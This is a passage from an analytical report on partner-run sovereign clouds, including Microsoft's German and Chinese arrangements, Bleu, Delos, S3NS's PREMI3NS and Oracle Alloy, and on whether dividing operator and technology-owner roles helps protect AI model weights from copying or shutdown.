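Clashes between governments over a partner-run cloud are still mostly hypothetical, but Microsoft has worked through a local operator in China since 2014 and tried something similar in Germany from 2016 to 2021. Neither cloud was built to protect model weights, so they offer little evidence about theft, but they are much better evidence about whether a division of roles lasts once customers have to pay for it.

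### Microsoft Cloud Deutschland

In November 2015 Microsoft announced a separate German cloud with data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. Many German customers distrusted American providers after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, and Microsoft was still fighting the warrant for emails in Ireland. It therefore appointed T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's corporate customer unit, as trustee. According to Deutsche Telekom (2015), T-Systems would control access to customers' data, which would stay in Germany.

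T-Systems had a smaller job than S3NS has. Microsoft's engineers still did much of the technical work, but they had no standing access to customers' data. An engineer who needed to repair a storage server had to ask T-Systems, which could let the engineer in for a limited time, watch the session and end it. A Microsoft spokesperson told E-Commerce Times, a trade news site, that T-Systems, as trustee, would perform or supervise any task that required access to the data or to the infrastructure holding it. Forrester's *Microsoft and T-Systems Find Innovative Solution To Address Customer Data Privacy Concerns* says the customer could also give Microsoft permission.

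Microsoft wrote that T-Systems held the "keys (physical and logical)" that controlled access to the data. This seems to mean control over doors and logins, not encryption keys. Once T-Systems had admitted an engineer to a running server, the protection depended on whether the person watching could recognize a harmful command. Many of the Pentagon's digital escorts lacked that skill.

On 31 August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for its partner-run German cloud. It said that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency it could offer. It also announced ordinary Azure regions in Germany, which it would run itself. Existing customers could stay on the old cloud and would get security updates but no new services. Microsoft shut that cloud down on 29 October 2021.

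As far as outsiders can tell, the safeguard worked but the business failed. The German press reported prices about 25 percent higher than those of Microsoft's ordinary cloud. Customers also had fewer features and found it awkward to work with colleagues whose accounts were in the global cloud. Most evidently cared more about German storage than about a German trustee, and the new regions offered that storage at the normal price. Nobody has publicly reported that a Microsoft engineer got around T-Systems, but this is weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because a small cloud attracts few attackers and a careful intruder might have escaped notice.

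The legal argument for a trustee was getting stronger when Microsoft abandoned the arrangement. An American appeals court had ruled for Microsoft in the Irish case in 2016, which made its ordinary European regions look safer. But the CLOUD Act overturned that result in March 2018, five months before Microsoft closed the German cloud to new customers.

The closure itself should concern model owners. Suppose a developer had let a German ministry host its model in Microsoft's German cloud because T-Systems controlled the logins. By 2021 the ministry would have had to move, most likely to a region that Microsoft ran alone. A developer with its own key service could have withheld the key from the new servers until the parties agreed on terms. Otherwise, it would have had to trust the ministry to ask before moving the model and Microsoft to delete the old copies. A hosting contract should therefore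 specify what happens to the weights if the operator leaves.

### The clouds in China

Chinese law has kept the same division of roles in place for more than a decade. 21Vianet, a Chinese company, runs Azure and Office 365 in China on software it licenses from Microsoft. Of Amazon's two Chinese cloud regions, Sinnet runs the one in Beijing and NWCD runs the one in Ningxia. Microsoft's and Amazon's Chinese clouds are separate from their global ones, so customers need separate accounts.

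In 2017 Amazon sold some of its physical equipment in Beijing to Sinnet for up to two billion yuan (about $300 million), explaining that Chinese law forbids non-Chinese companies to own or operate certain cloud technology. It kept the intellectual property. Amazon says it has since provided technology, guidance and expertise, but it is unclear from that description whether its engineers can log in when something breaks. Microsoft says its staff get access to its Chinese cloud only temporarily and with 21Vianet's approval, which is closer to the German model.

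Customers can create their own encryption keys in both clouds, but the key services run inside the operator's data centres. According to AWS's documentation, the hardware key stores in its Chinese regions are certified by China's state cryptography authority, and the AWS feature that lets customers keep keys in an external system is not available in those regions. A foreign developer that wanted to keep its key abroad would have to build the connection itself.

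In August 2017, Sinnet emailed its customers telling them to delete any software for getting around China's internet censorship or risk losing their service. Amazon said that Sinnet was responsible for making sure its customers followed Chinese law. In a sense the division of roles worked as intended, because the local company answered to the local government and the technology owner stayed out of it. A developer whose model was in that data centre could expect the same from both companies if Beijing became interested in the weights.

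An operator's owner can also change while its name and contracts stay the same. In late 2023 a company controlled by the Shandong provincial government agreed to buy about 42 percent of the shares in 21Vianet's parent, VNET. A developer that had investigated 21Vianet as a private company would have needed to investigate it again. SecNumCloud's caps on non-European shareholders wouldn't prevent a similar purchase in France by a French or other European buyer.

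The owners of the best-known American models have kept their weights out of these clouds. In 2024 Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could use OpenAI's models through regions outside China, which didn't require putting the weights in 21Vianet's data centres. As of 2025, Amazon didn't offer Bedrock, its service for models such as Anthropic's Claude, in either Chinese region. This is weak evidence that developers distrust local operators, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell directly to customers in China either, and the American and Chinese governments both restrict such models for their own reasons. The evidence would be much stronger if the developers had kept their models out of a partner-run cloud in a friendly country.

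The Chinese clouds probably outlasted the German one because their customers couldn't switch to a region that Microsoft or Amazon ran. France has now partly restricted switching too, by requiring qualified clouds for the state's sensitive data. Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* dates this requirement from 22 August 2026. A French ministry that finds S3NS too expensive can't move that data to an ordinary Google region, whereas T-Systems's customers could move to an ordinary Microsoft one. But the ministry can move to OVHcloud or another qualified French company, so S3NS still has to compete.

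### Bleu and Delos: the same supplier, two countries

Microsoft is again using local operators in Europe, with stricter separation than in 2016. Bleu in France and Delos in Germany both run Azure and Microsoft 365 on separate infrastructure. Converge Digest described the original plan for Bleu as data centres strictly separated from Microsoft's and run entirely by Bleu's own staff in France. For Delos, european.cloud claims that the infrastructure is physically separate and that Microsoft does not interfere in operations. If these descriptions are accurate, Microsoft's engineers no longer work inside the cloud under a trustee's supervision.

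Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, says in the Capgemini Research Institute interview *From Policy to Platform* (2026) that the IT company Capgemini and the telecom company Orange each own half of Bleu. Delos belongs to SAP, the German business software company. Coumaros refuses to serve companies outside the EU, because an American business could bring Bleu under the foreign laws it is supposed to avoid. This is a sensible precaution, but Capgemini earns more than a quarter of its revenue in North America, and SAP also has a large American business. American prosecutors could therefore try to get the data through these parent companies, as they could with Thales.

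Delos also has a contract with Arvato Systems, an IT company in the Bertelsmann group (Delos Cloud, 2024). A model owner should ask whether Arvato's staff have administrator logins, since "operated by Delos" might include staff from both companies.

#### Updates and emergencies

Neither company has described its update checks in as much detail as S3NS has. Coumaros speaks mainly about data. He says SecNumCloud requires complete visibility of everything that passes between Microsoft and Bleu's cloud, all of which must be "known, expected, and audited". One of his examples is threat detection software, which works best when it collects reports from customers worldwide and so conflicts with strict limits on outgoing data. Such software often has deep access to the machines it protects, so on a server that holds weights, Bleu would have to control what it reads as well as what it sends.

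A short directory entry on european.cloud claims that public authorities audit and control the updates to Delos. If they do this thoroughly, a model owner gets an outside check on both the code and the operator. But the entry doesn't explain whether the authorities inspect the programs or approve a procedure.

LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d'obéissance » ?*, which reports on a January 2026 post by Vincent Strubel of ANSSI, estimates that S3NS and Bleu could each keep their clouds working for six to twelve months without updates. Bleu hadn't yet opened for general use, so the figure for Bleu can't come from long experience with customers.

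Bleu and Delos have made some preparations for a cut-off. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) announced a Franco-German alliance for technical and operational help in a crisis, along with Delos's emergency agreement with Microsoft. According to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*, Bleu sees the alliance mainly as a way to set up practical processes for mutual help. This makes sense because both companies run the same software and need the same scarce engineers. However, a US government decision would probably affect both at once, so neither could count on the other still getting updates. Engineers who came from France to repair Delos might also need access to the machines that hold a developer's weights, even though the developer wouldn't have vetted those engineers.

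#### Qualifications and customers

Bleu did not yet have ANSSI's SecNumCloud qualification in May 2026, when Coumaros described its environment as "ANSSI-certified". ANSSI accepts an application at J0, approves an evaluation plan at J1 and makes its decision at J3, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : NumSpot valide le jalon J1 pour cinq services PaaS*. Bleu reached J1 in November 2025. In September 2026, ChannelNews' *Bleu obtient les certifications ISO 27001 et HDS* reported that Bleu had received certificates for security management and health data hosting but was still working on SecNumCloud. FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu* (2026), a sponsored article, gave the end of 2026 as the expected qualification date. Such dates can slip. Clubic reports that Free Pro, another French provider, expected the process to take 18 to 24 months but needed nearly 35.

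Bleu has nevertheless started operating commercially. Clapaud (2026), in *Le cloud Bleu est là*, reported in October that it had reached general availability with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. Coumaros names the power company EDF, Dassault Aviation, the bank Crédit Mutuel and Orange as customers, each using Bleu for only part of its work. He says some banks want Bleu as a backup in case Microsoft can't serve them, because moving from Azure to Bleu is easier than moving to different software. If a bank included a model in such a backup, a second operator would hold a copy of the weights.

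Converge Digest reports that the business arm of Orange, one of Bleu's owners, began moving 70 percent of its IT infrastructure to Bleu after assessing more than 400 applications. It kept the highly sensitive applications on its own private cloud, whereas Thales put sensitive engineering work on PREMI3NS. Orange may only have been waiting for Bleu's qualification, but a developer with valuable weights could reasonably ask why Orange doesn't yet use Bleu for its most sensitive systems.

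The software company Snowflake announced in October that it plans to offer its data and AI platform on Bleu. According to Snowflake's *Un cloud souverain pour la France*, a European partner would operate the platform. A customer running a model there might then rely on Microsoft's underlying code, Bleu's staff to run the machines and another company's staff to run the software that handles the model.

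Delos seems to be further behind. In 2024 it planned to offer its first Azure services for evaluation in the first half of 2025, with more services and Office 365 following in the second half. BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks* cites SAP announcements of a pilot with the Stuttgart state theatre in May 2026 and of 15 partner companies in June. The pilot is a good test of email and file sharing, but a theatre faces less risk from espionage than a ministry does. SAP and Microsoft are also working with OpenAI on a service for German public employees that would run on Delos.

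Delos's official assurance is harder to judge than Bleu's because Delos doesn't seem to have anything like SecNumCloud's published milestones. Delos aims to meet all of BSI's requirements for cloud platforms. DATAGROUP, a reseller of Delos's services, says Delos meets "key requirements" of BSI's red lines, including local storage and technical self-sufficiency, but leaves open whether it meets the others.

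Bleu and Delos are too new to show whether the division of roles will last. The first real test will probably come when early customers renew their contracts and compare the price with Microsoft's own European offers. Bleu has an advantage there because French law will bring it customers once it has the qualification. Delos depends more on German authorities choosing to buy from it.

### Core42's controls on Microsoft's cloud

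In the United Arab Emirates, Core42 sells a sovereign cloud that still runs on Microsoft's Azure regions, with Core42's own control software, Insight, on top. Core42 says Insight helps customers classify their data, restrict where it goes and manage encryption. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's government signed a multi-year agreement with Core42 and Microsoft for a system that can handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day. The arrangement therefore has at least one large customer, which Delos doesn't yet have.

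Microsoft remains the operator beneath the local layer, so the product is much closer to CRYPT3NS than to PREMI3NS. Core42 could block a ministry from placing a model in the wrong region or refuse a request for a key, but it couldn't keep the servers running if Microsoft closed the account. Core42 is also a less independent check on Microsoft than T-Systems was, because Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in Core42's parent, G42, in 2024 and took a seat on its board.

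This arrangement may be acceptable to a foreign developer that already trusts Microsoft with its weights, provided that Core42's staff can set account policies without logging in to the model server. It is much less useful to an Emirati ministry that fears being cut off from the service.

### Amazon's European cloud

Amazon decided against a local operator in Europe. Its European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg in January 2026 under German subsidiaries that Amazon owns. Amazon says the cloud can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that selected staff in Europe have access to a copy of the source code. LeMagIT notes that Amazon is the only one of the three big American providers to have kept sole control of its technology, and that its European cloud can't meet SecNumCloud's criteria.

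German managers might refuse an illegal order from Amazon. But the owner of a German limited company can normally instruct and replace its managers, so they are less independent of Amazon than S3NS's managers are of Google. Strubel argues in the January post that SecNumCloud's rules on location and ownership are the only known way to deal with the risk from non-European law.

This is the simplest arrangement for a developer that already keeps weights at Amazon, because one corporate group writes the software, employs the administrators and is responsible for both. Amazon also has no partner that could lose interest, as in effect happened to T-Systems's customers, but it could still close the cloud if too few people bought it.

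The table below covers these clouds along with S3NS and Oracle Alloy. "Documented" means an official decision, legal terms or technical documentation supports the entry. "Claimed" means the entry is based on announcements, interviews or partners' descriptions.

| Cloud | Operator | Technology owner | Key holder | Technology owner's remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Cloud Deutschland (closed) | Microsoft, with T-Systems controlling access (claimed) | Microsoft (documented) | T-Systems for logins (claimed); encryption keys unclear | With T-Systems's or the customer's permission (claimed) |
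| Azure in China | 21Vianet (documented) | Microsoft (documented) | Customer, through a key service that 21Vianet runs (documented) | Temporary, with 21Vianet's approval (claimed) |
| AWS in China | Sinnet and NWCD (documented) | AWS (documented) | Customer, through a key service inside the cloud (documented) | Apparently unpublished |
| Bleu | Bleu (claimed) | Microsoft (documented) | Apparently unpublished | No access to customers' data (claimed; qualification pending) |
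| Delos | Delos, with Arvato's role unclear (claimed) | Microsoft (documented) | Apparently unpublished | None in operations (claimed) |
| Core42 on Azure | Microsoft, with Core42's controls on top (claimed) | Microsoft (documented) | Core42 or the customer (claimed) | Microsoft runs the underlying cloud (documented) |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's German subsidiaries (documented) | AWS (documented) | Customer, through AWS's key service (documented) | Staff in the EU run it without outside control (claimed) |
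| S3NS's PREMI3NS | S3NS (documented) | Google (documented) | S3NS by default (claimed) | No access to customers' data (documented) |
| Oracle Alloy | Local partner for routine work, Oracle for the rest (documented) | Oracle (documented) | Partner or customer (claimed) | Permanent management link (documented) |

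## Which AI models have been placed in partner-run clouds

A developer that puts unpublished weights in a partner-run cloud takes the risk that the operator will copy them. Few developers have publicly done so. In late November 2026, PREMI3NS could run models that anyone can download, but its customers were still waiting for Gemini. Google had announced in April 2025 that it would install Gemini in customers' data centres, so it doesn't insist on keeping the weights in its own buildings.

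### Hosted weights, remote calls and open weights

When a company announces that a model is "available" in a sovereign cloud, the weights may or may not be on the operator's machines. With hosted weights, the operator stores the weights in its data centre and runs the model on its own GPUs. With a remote call, the operator's cloud contains only a chat page or a program that sends each question to a model elsewhere and displays the answer. The developer's weights stay where they were, and a government customer's questions leave the partner-run cloud.

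Hosted weights may also be open, meaning the developer has published them for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Llama's presence on PREMI3NS doesn't show that Meta trusts S3NS, because S3NS's staff could download the same weights anyway.

A buyer can find out whether a model is hosted in the partner's cloud or accessed remotely by asking what would happen if the cloud lost its outside connections. A hosted model would keep working, at least until it needed a key from abroad, while a remote one would stop immediately.

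### PREMI3NS runs open models and waits for Gemini

Wavestone's *IA de confiance avec S3NS* (2026), a guide that the French consultancy wrote with S3NS and Google Cloud, lists Gemma, Mistral and Llama as models that customers can run on PREMI3NS. Gemma is Google's family of open models. Google's GKE Autopilot service starts the customer's container on S3NS's machines and adds copies when demand rises. The customer manages the model.

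The first private weights on PREMI3NS therefore probably belong to its customers. A company that fine-tunes Llama on its own files creates a version that nobody else can download and has to trust S3NS's administrators with it. This is evidence of trust, but it comes from customers that chose a French operator partly for French protection.

When the guide came out in February, however, customers reached Gemini through Google's public cloud and paid for it by the token. Wavestone and its co-authors say such ready-made services are accessible on Google's cloud or on CRYPT3NS, which also runs on Google's machines.

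An agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks, can run in a partner's cloud while its model runs elsewhere. The guide suggests building an agent with Google's design tool in the public cloud, exporting the code, and running it on PREMI3NS. The exported code contains the agent's instructions and the list of tools it may use, but not the model. If the ministry builds an agent around Gemini and moves only the code, the agent still has to send its questions to Google. To keep those questions inside PREMI3NS, the ministry would have to switch the agent to an open model and test it again.

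S3NS told Patience in early 2026 that Gemini would reach PREMI3NS "at some point in the future", after a catalogue of open models planned for the second half of the year. The plan seems to have moved forward since then. Bada (2026), in *« Nous devons respecter les lois américaines »*, wrote on 22 November that Gemini was due to follow and that the platform's documentation already listed Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. He was relaying LeMagIT's coverage, and the listing itself is weak evidence because PREMI3NS is a copy of Google Cloud and S3NS may have copied some of the documentation too.

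More recent announcements are about applications. On 4 December, IBM and S3NS said they had put Maximo, IBM's software for maintaining industrial equipment, on PREMI3NS. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Adopt AI* (2026), Maximo predicts breakdowns and includes an AI assistant for technicians. The assistant could use a model inside PREMI3NS or call one elsewhere, so a power company that cares where the model runs would need to ask IBM. Running on a qualified cloud doesn't make an application SecNumCloud-qualified, according to the same article.

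### Gemini in other people's buildings

Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud on servers at the customer's site, in either a connected version or an air-gapped one with no link to outside networks. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, with a public preview starting in the third quarter of 2025. He also said the US government had authorized the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work.

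Google does most of the work on the model itself. According to Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025), Dell's technicians install the servers, while Google installs, updates and supports the Gemini software. The customer guards the building and sends questions through an interface. Shirodkar also suggests letting the model look things up in the customer's documents, which he says makes fine-tuning unnecessary. If customers follow this advice, nobody on site has a reason to handle the weights.

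Neither Shirodkar nor Dell identifies who holds the key to Gemini's weights, though both mention Nvidia's confidential computing as a general security feature. Google most likely holds the key for the connected version, because it installs the model and is connected to the server. An air-gapped server can't get a key from Google, so whatever unlocks the weights has to be in the building, probably inside tamper-resistant hardware. The building's owner could attack that hardware for months without Google noticing.

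(In November Google also launched a preview of encryption with external keys. The customer holds those keys and uses them to protect its own data, so they don't settle who can unlock Gemini.)

The hardware may protect the weights less than the first announcements implied. Those announcements were about Blackwell GPUs, but Bada reports that Google's demonstration in Brussels on 17 November used a Dell machine with eight Nvidia H200s. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100, which doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory. The demonstration ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. Google would lose much less if somebody stole that model than if they stole Gemini 4, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what Google would do with its best weights.

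By charging for Gemini per server rather than per token, Google also gives up a useful sign of misuse. Under per-token billing, a sudden jump in use might reveal that somebody had started an unauthorized copy or was collecting answers to train an imitation. With a per-server licence, Google has little reason to count tokens, and Dell promises customers unlimited use without tracking. Google would still know how many servers it had licensed.

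Press reports in April 2026 named Cirrascale, an American company that rents out AI servers, as another host for Gemini. Cirrascale is more like S3NS than a bank with a server on its own premises is, because it runs machines for other people. But the two arrangements would still differ if Google's engineers install and update the model at Cirrascale, as they do with Dell's servers. S3NS's staff would have to do that work themselves, because Google's engineers have no access to PREMI3NS.

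The air-gapped version comes closest to PREMI3NS, since a customer or partner, rather than Google, may operate it. Google evidently accepts the risk for some buyers. But American agencies that handle Top Secret files are unusually safe hosts for an American company's weights, and few of the reasons for trusting them apply to a foreign operator.

Bada also found a discrepancy about disconnection. Jai Haridas, Google's vice president for sovereign cloud, spoke of a fully disconnected version of the offer demonstrated in Brussels, while the offer's documentation describes a link to Google's control plane. A ministry afraid of being cut off would want the disconnected version, but the link would give Google, as the model owner, more control over its weights.

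### OpenAI for Germany

SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for people who work in government and research, in September 2025. They planned to launch it in 2026 and run it on Delos, SAP's cloud built on Microsoft technology. SAP also said it would expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI work.

The GPUs are the best sign that SAP wants to run models on Delos and not just send requests to OpenAI, because a chat page that calls a model elsewhere needs hardly any. They don't prove that OpenAI will hand over the weights of its best models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, which SAP could run on Delos without OpenAI having to trust anyone there with secret weights. An OpenAI-branded service could use gpt-oss for sensitive files, a closed model on Delos for other work, or remote calls for some requests.

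If OpenAI puts a closed model on Delos, it will be the clearest case so far of a leading American developer trusting a partner-run cloud. Microsoft already serves OpenAI's models from its own data centres, so the move would extend access to the staff of Delos and perhaps those of its contractor Arvato. OpenAI would need to decide whether to keep the key to the weights. A German agency should also ask whether OpenAI will keep it, because OpenAI could use the key to stop the service.

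Bleu also runs Azure, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models elsewhere. Bleu's customers don't necessarily get those models with the platform, because OpenAI owns the weights and the licence for Azure's software doesn't automatically cover them.

### Models through Oracle Alloy

Oracle, unlike Google, has no leading model of its own to protect. ITPro's *A lot of other cloud vendors have been let off the hook* (2026) describes it as neutral between developers, with no exclusive deal with a major laboratory. Oracle formed an early partnership with the Canadian developer Cohere in 2023. Cohere and other developers have to decide for themselves whether to trust the operators with their weights, so Oracle's willingness to offer AI services on Alloy isn't evidence that any of them do.

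Nathan Thomas, a product manager at Oracle, told ITPro that all 150 of the cloud's services are available in every size and type of installation, at the same price. If so, an Alloy operator should be able to offer Oracle's generative AI service, but Oracle can provide it without storing every model on site.

Gemini is the best example of a model that a cloud provider can sell without holding its weights. In August 2025, Oracle announced that it would sell access to Gemini through its generative AI service, using a connection to Google's Vertex AI platform, so customers' requests to Gemini go to Google. If du offered Gemini in the Emirates this way, an Emirati ministry would deal with du and choose the model from Oracle's menu, but its questions would still go to Google. Du's administrators would never have the weights, and du couldn't keep Gemini running if Google withdrew it.

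Du says that its Alloy customers can use generative AI, but this could mean open or closed models hosted in du's cloud, or remote calls to models hosted elsewhere. A ministry that wants to know where its questions go has to check each model, because models offered through the same service may run in different places. Stc's plans for Saudi Arabia are similarly unclear. Neither operator's announcement is good evidence that a developer has sent closed weights to the Gulf.

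The table sets these cases beside a locally built French cloud.

| Cloud | Models | Where the weights are | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMI3NS | Gemma, Mistral, Llama | In S3NS's data centres; also public | Customers can run them |
| PREMI3NS | Gemini | Presumably in S3NS's data centres | Planned |
| CRYPT3NS | Gemini | In Google's data centres | Accessible |
| Google Distributed Cloud | Gemini | On the customer's site | On offer |
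| Delos | OpenAI's models | Unclear | Announced for 2026 |
| Oracle Alloy | Varies by operator | At Google for Gemini; otherwise depends on the model | Varies by operator |
| OUTSCALE | Mistral's commercial models | Apparently in OUTSCALE's data centres | On offer |

OUTSCALE is a French cloud company that belongs to the software group Dassault Systèmes. Its *Large Sovereign Language Models as a Service (LLMaaS)* offers Mistral's models through a partnership with Mistral. One of them, Mistral Small 3.1, has open weights, so offering it doesn't show that Mistral trusts a local operator with private weights. Codestral, a model for writing software, is better evidence of that trust if OUTSCALE has one of the later versions that Mistral didn't publish. Even then, Mistral and OUTSCALE are both French companies that can sue each other in French courts, unlike Google and an operator in the Gulf.

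### Why Gemini was late

In February, S3NS couldn't offer Gemini or Gemma as a ready-made service on PREMI3NS. It didn't have the software that stores models, runs them and charges for their use. Google has already published Gemma's weights, so fear of theft can't explain why that model was missing, though it might seem to explain Gemini's delay. Wavestone and its co-authors expected the first parts of Vertex AI on PREMI3NS from 2026 and a fuller set of generative services by 2027.

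The missing software doesn't explain why open models were to come first on the same platform. The planned catalogue also at first left out closed models from other developers, such as Anthropic's Claude, which Google sells in its public cloud. Fear of theft would explain this order. So would slow negotiations over prices and licences, since Google can add an open model under its public licence without further consent.

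S3NS takes Google's programs apart, which may also be an obstacle. Gemini's serving software could reveal how Google makes the model fast and cheap to run, so Google may not want S3NS to examine it. If Google protected the weights by keeping the key itself, it could also prevent Gemini from restarting. S3NS has promised its customers independence from such decisions by Google, so the two companies would have to agree on which of them gives way.

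Qualification probably accounts for only part of the wait. S3NS now expects it to take one month, and even the six months that the first services needed wouldn't explain a delay with no end date. Cloud Temple, another French provider, already offers language models on infrastructure with the SecNumCloud qualification. S3NS might be able to run Gemini on its own infrastructure before ANSSI qualifies the Gemini service, but customers legally required to use a qualified service would still have to wait. The German sister cloud adds another delay. It applied to the German cybersecurity agency on 1 October and expects its certificates in early 2027, Bada reports.

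Chips may be in short supply, but the type of chip isn't the obstacle for a small model. Google mostly runs Gemini on processors it designs itself, but it has had a version for Nvidia's GPUs since 2025. The machine in Brussels had eight H200s with about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, while eight of PREMI3NS's H100s have about 640. Gemini 2.5 Flash might fit with some adjustment, but a larger model might need several servers. S3NS would also have to reserve those servers instead of renting them to customers for their own models.

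Idle servers would make Gemini expensive for S3NS to run. A server costs about the same to own whether it is busy or not. If Google kept its servers busy 60 percent of the time and S3NS kept its own busy 10 percent, each answer would cost S3NS six times as much in hardware. S3NS's prices are only 15 to 20 percent above Google's, according to Bada, so it would have to charge far more for Gemini or find many users quickly. An open model has the same problem if S3NS offers it as a service, but customers who install the model themselves pay for the idle time.

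Demand is growing, though it is hard to tell how much is for closed models. S3NS had 68 clients in February and more than 130 in November. In October the Paris taxi company G7 announced that it would use PREMI3NS for AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *G7 choisit le cloud SecNumCloud de S3NS*, it was testing a voice assistant for drivers and a chat assistant for staff, and planned to host both there eventually. Open models may be good enough for both assistants. According to LeMagIT, S3NS's chief executive, Falque, told the February meeting that the original 27 services met 60 to 70 percent of customers' needs, which suggests that most of S3NS's business doesn't depend on Gemini. Patience thinks Google's models will be decisive for organizations that want the most capable AI under French control, but they may be a small share of the 130.

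The terms on which Google offers Gemini through S3NS should help show which of these explanations is right. If Google waits until S3NS has Blackwell GPUs and then keeps the key to the weights, it was probably worried about copying. If it lets Gemini run on the existing H100s with keys that S3NS controls, the delay was more likely about software, cost or contracts.

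## Whether splitting the roles reduces or multiplies the parties with access

If Google is holding Gemini back from PREMI3NS because it fears copying, it must be worried about S3NS, since Google already has the weights. For Google, S3NS is an extra party with access, but for another American developer, S3NS replaces Google. A developer therefore needs to know which companies in the contract could get to the weights on their own, as well as how many companies there are.

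### Who could act alone

The table places the developer's unreleased model that the ministry uses in five clouds. Each cell has three answers, in the order copy, alter, stop. "Joint" means a second party would have to help or miss something it should have caught. "Slowly" means one party could do it alone, but over months, by withholding updates. A question mark means the public evidence is inconclusive.

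The last column assumes a cloud run like PREMI3NS, with the developer's own program on protected servers. The other columns assume ordinary servers. The key-holder row shows what a separate company would gain by holding the keys. If the operator or the developer holds them, it has the powers in its own row and in the key-holder row.

| Party | Provider-run region | Oracle Alloy | PREMI3NS | Disconnected partner-run cloud | Partner-run cloud with confidential computing |
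|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology owner | Alone / alone / alone | Alone? / alone? / alone | Joint / joint / slowly? | Joint / joint / slowly? | Joint? / joint? / slowly? |
| Operator | Same company | Alone? / alone? / alone | Alone / alone / alone | Alone / alone / alone | Alone? / alone? / alone |
| Key holder | Joint / joint / alone | Joint / joint / alone | Joint / joint / alone | Joint / joint / alone | Joint / joint / alone |
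| Host state | Joint? / joint? / alone | Joint / joint / alone | Joint / joint / alone | Joint / joint / alone | Joint? / joint? / alone |
| Chip maker | Joint? / joint? / no? | Joint? / joint? / no? | Joint? / joint? / no? | Joint? / joint? / no? | Joint / joint / alone? |
| Model owner | Has them / alone / alone | Has them / alone / alone | Has them / alone / alone | Has them / joint / joint | Has them / alone / alone |

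Alloy seems to be the only arrangement in which splitting the roles adds a company that could copy the weights on its own. A provider-run region has one such company, and so do PREMI3NS and the disconnected cloud, though it is a different company. Alloy probably has two, because Oracle keeps its management link and the operator may have its own administrator logins. Confidential computing could reduce the number to zero, but only on chips that withstand physical attack.

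Far more parties could stop the model. If a separate company holds the keys, three to five parties could each stop it alone in every column, not counting the slow route. Confidential computing may add the chip maker, because if it stopped vouching for its processors, the developer's key service would refuse the next restart.

Google's entries for PREMI3NS are based partly on Google's own description. Gupta and Haridas, in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, write that the design prevents Google from remotely accessing or shutting down customers' programs. If the connection to Google is cut, the partner changes the keys and can keep operating for up to 12 months. They also write that the partner can block updates "in exceptional circumstances". That sounds like less control than S3NS describes, since in its account nothing runs until S3NS approves it. Both accounts could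 be true if S3NS may inspect every update but is expected to install nearly all of them.

The sources also differ on Google staff's access. Google Cloud's *The S3NS universe*, a conference announcement, promises "zero physical and logical access by Google personnel". Beckett (2026), in *Sovereignty as an SRE problem*, describes "limited and supervised assistance from Google". He worked on the project as a reliability engineer at Google from 2023 to 2026. Both descriptions can be true if Google's engineers advise and S3NS's staff enter the commands. Beckett adds that deep changes still come from the people who wrote the code. "Joint" therefore seems the right entry for Google, rather than "not at all".

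Google has no network connection to the disconnected cloud. Deutsche Telekom's *Ultra-secure air-gapped Google Cloud hosted by T-Systems* describes a version with its own control plane, in which T-Systems staff in Germany manage the updates. This gives much protection against Google but none against T-Systems, which could still copy a model alone. The model's owner also loses its connection, so it would need T-Systems's help even to replace a faulty version of the model.

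The table counts organizations, but an insider is one person. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve every change to sensitive code, and for several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the approval, for example with a command that forces a change into the code. An operator with a two-person rule would still be "alone" in the table, because its managers could instruct both employees, but a disgruntled administrator would need a colleague willing to collude.

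### Either party, or both

Suppose that in any year the technology owner has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights, the operator a 4 percent chance, and a contractor with administrator logins a 1 percent chance. These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the calculation works.

If any one of the three suffices for a theft, the weights stay safe only if all three companies keep them safe. When the failures are independent, the yearly chance of loss is

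1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.069

or 6.9 percent, against 2 percent if the technology owner has the weights to itself. Over five years, the figures are about 30 percent and 10 percent.

A second company may catch the first one misusing its access, which was the best argument for having an extra operator. But in this example, three companies would be as safe as the technology owner alone only if watching one another cut each company's chance of failure by about 70 percent.

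The calculation differs for PREMI3NS because S3NS replaces Google. With these numbers, the developer's figure would rise from 2 percent to 4 percent, though a more careful S3NS could reverse the increase.

The result is very different if a thief needs both the technology owner and the operator:

0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008

That is 0.08 percent, 25 times better than the technology owner alone. But multiplying the two chances is valid only if one company's failure makes the other's no more likely. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw that defeats both companies at once:

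1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.0008) = 0.0108

The chance of loss is now about 1.1 percent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. If the operator halved its own risk through better vetting, the total would fall only from 1.08 to 1.04 percent, so the money would be much better spent looking for weaknesses the companies have in common. The two-party rule is still worth having, because the chance of the shared flaw would have to reach about 1.9 percent before the technology owner alone was just as safe.

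### Failures that come in pairs

Partner-run clouds share an obvious weakness because the operator watches the technology owner partly through the owner's own software. Google Cloud says its partner combines logs from the security systems the partner controls with logs from Google's software, then monitors the result for anomalies. If an intruder used a flaw in Google's hypervisor that left no trace in Google's logs, a partner such as S3NS would have only the logs from its own systems to detect the intrusion.

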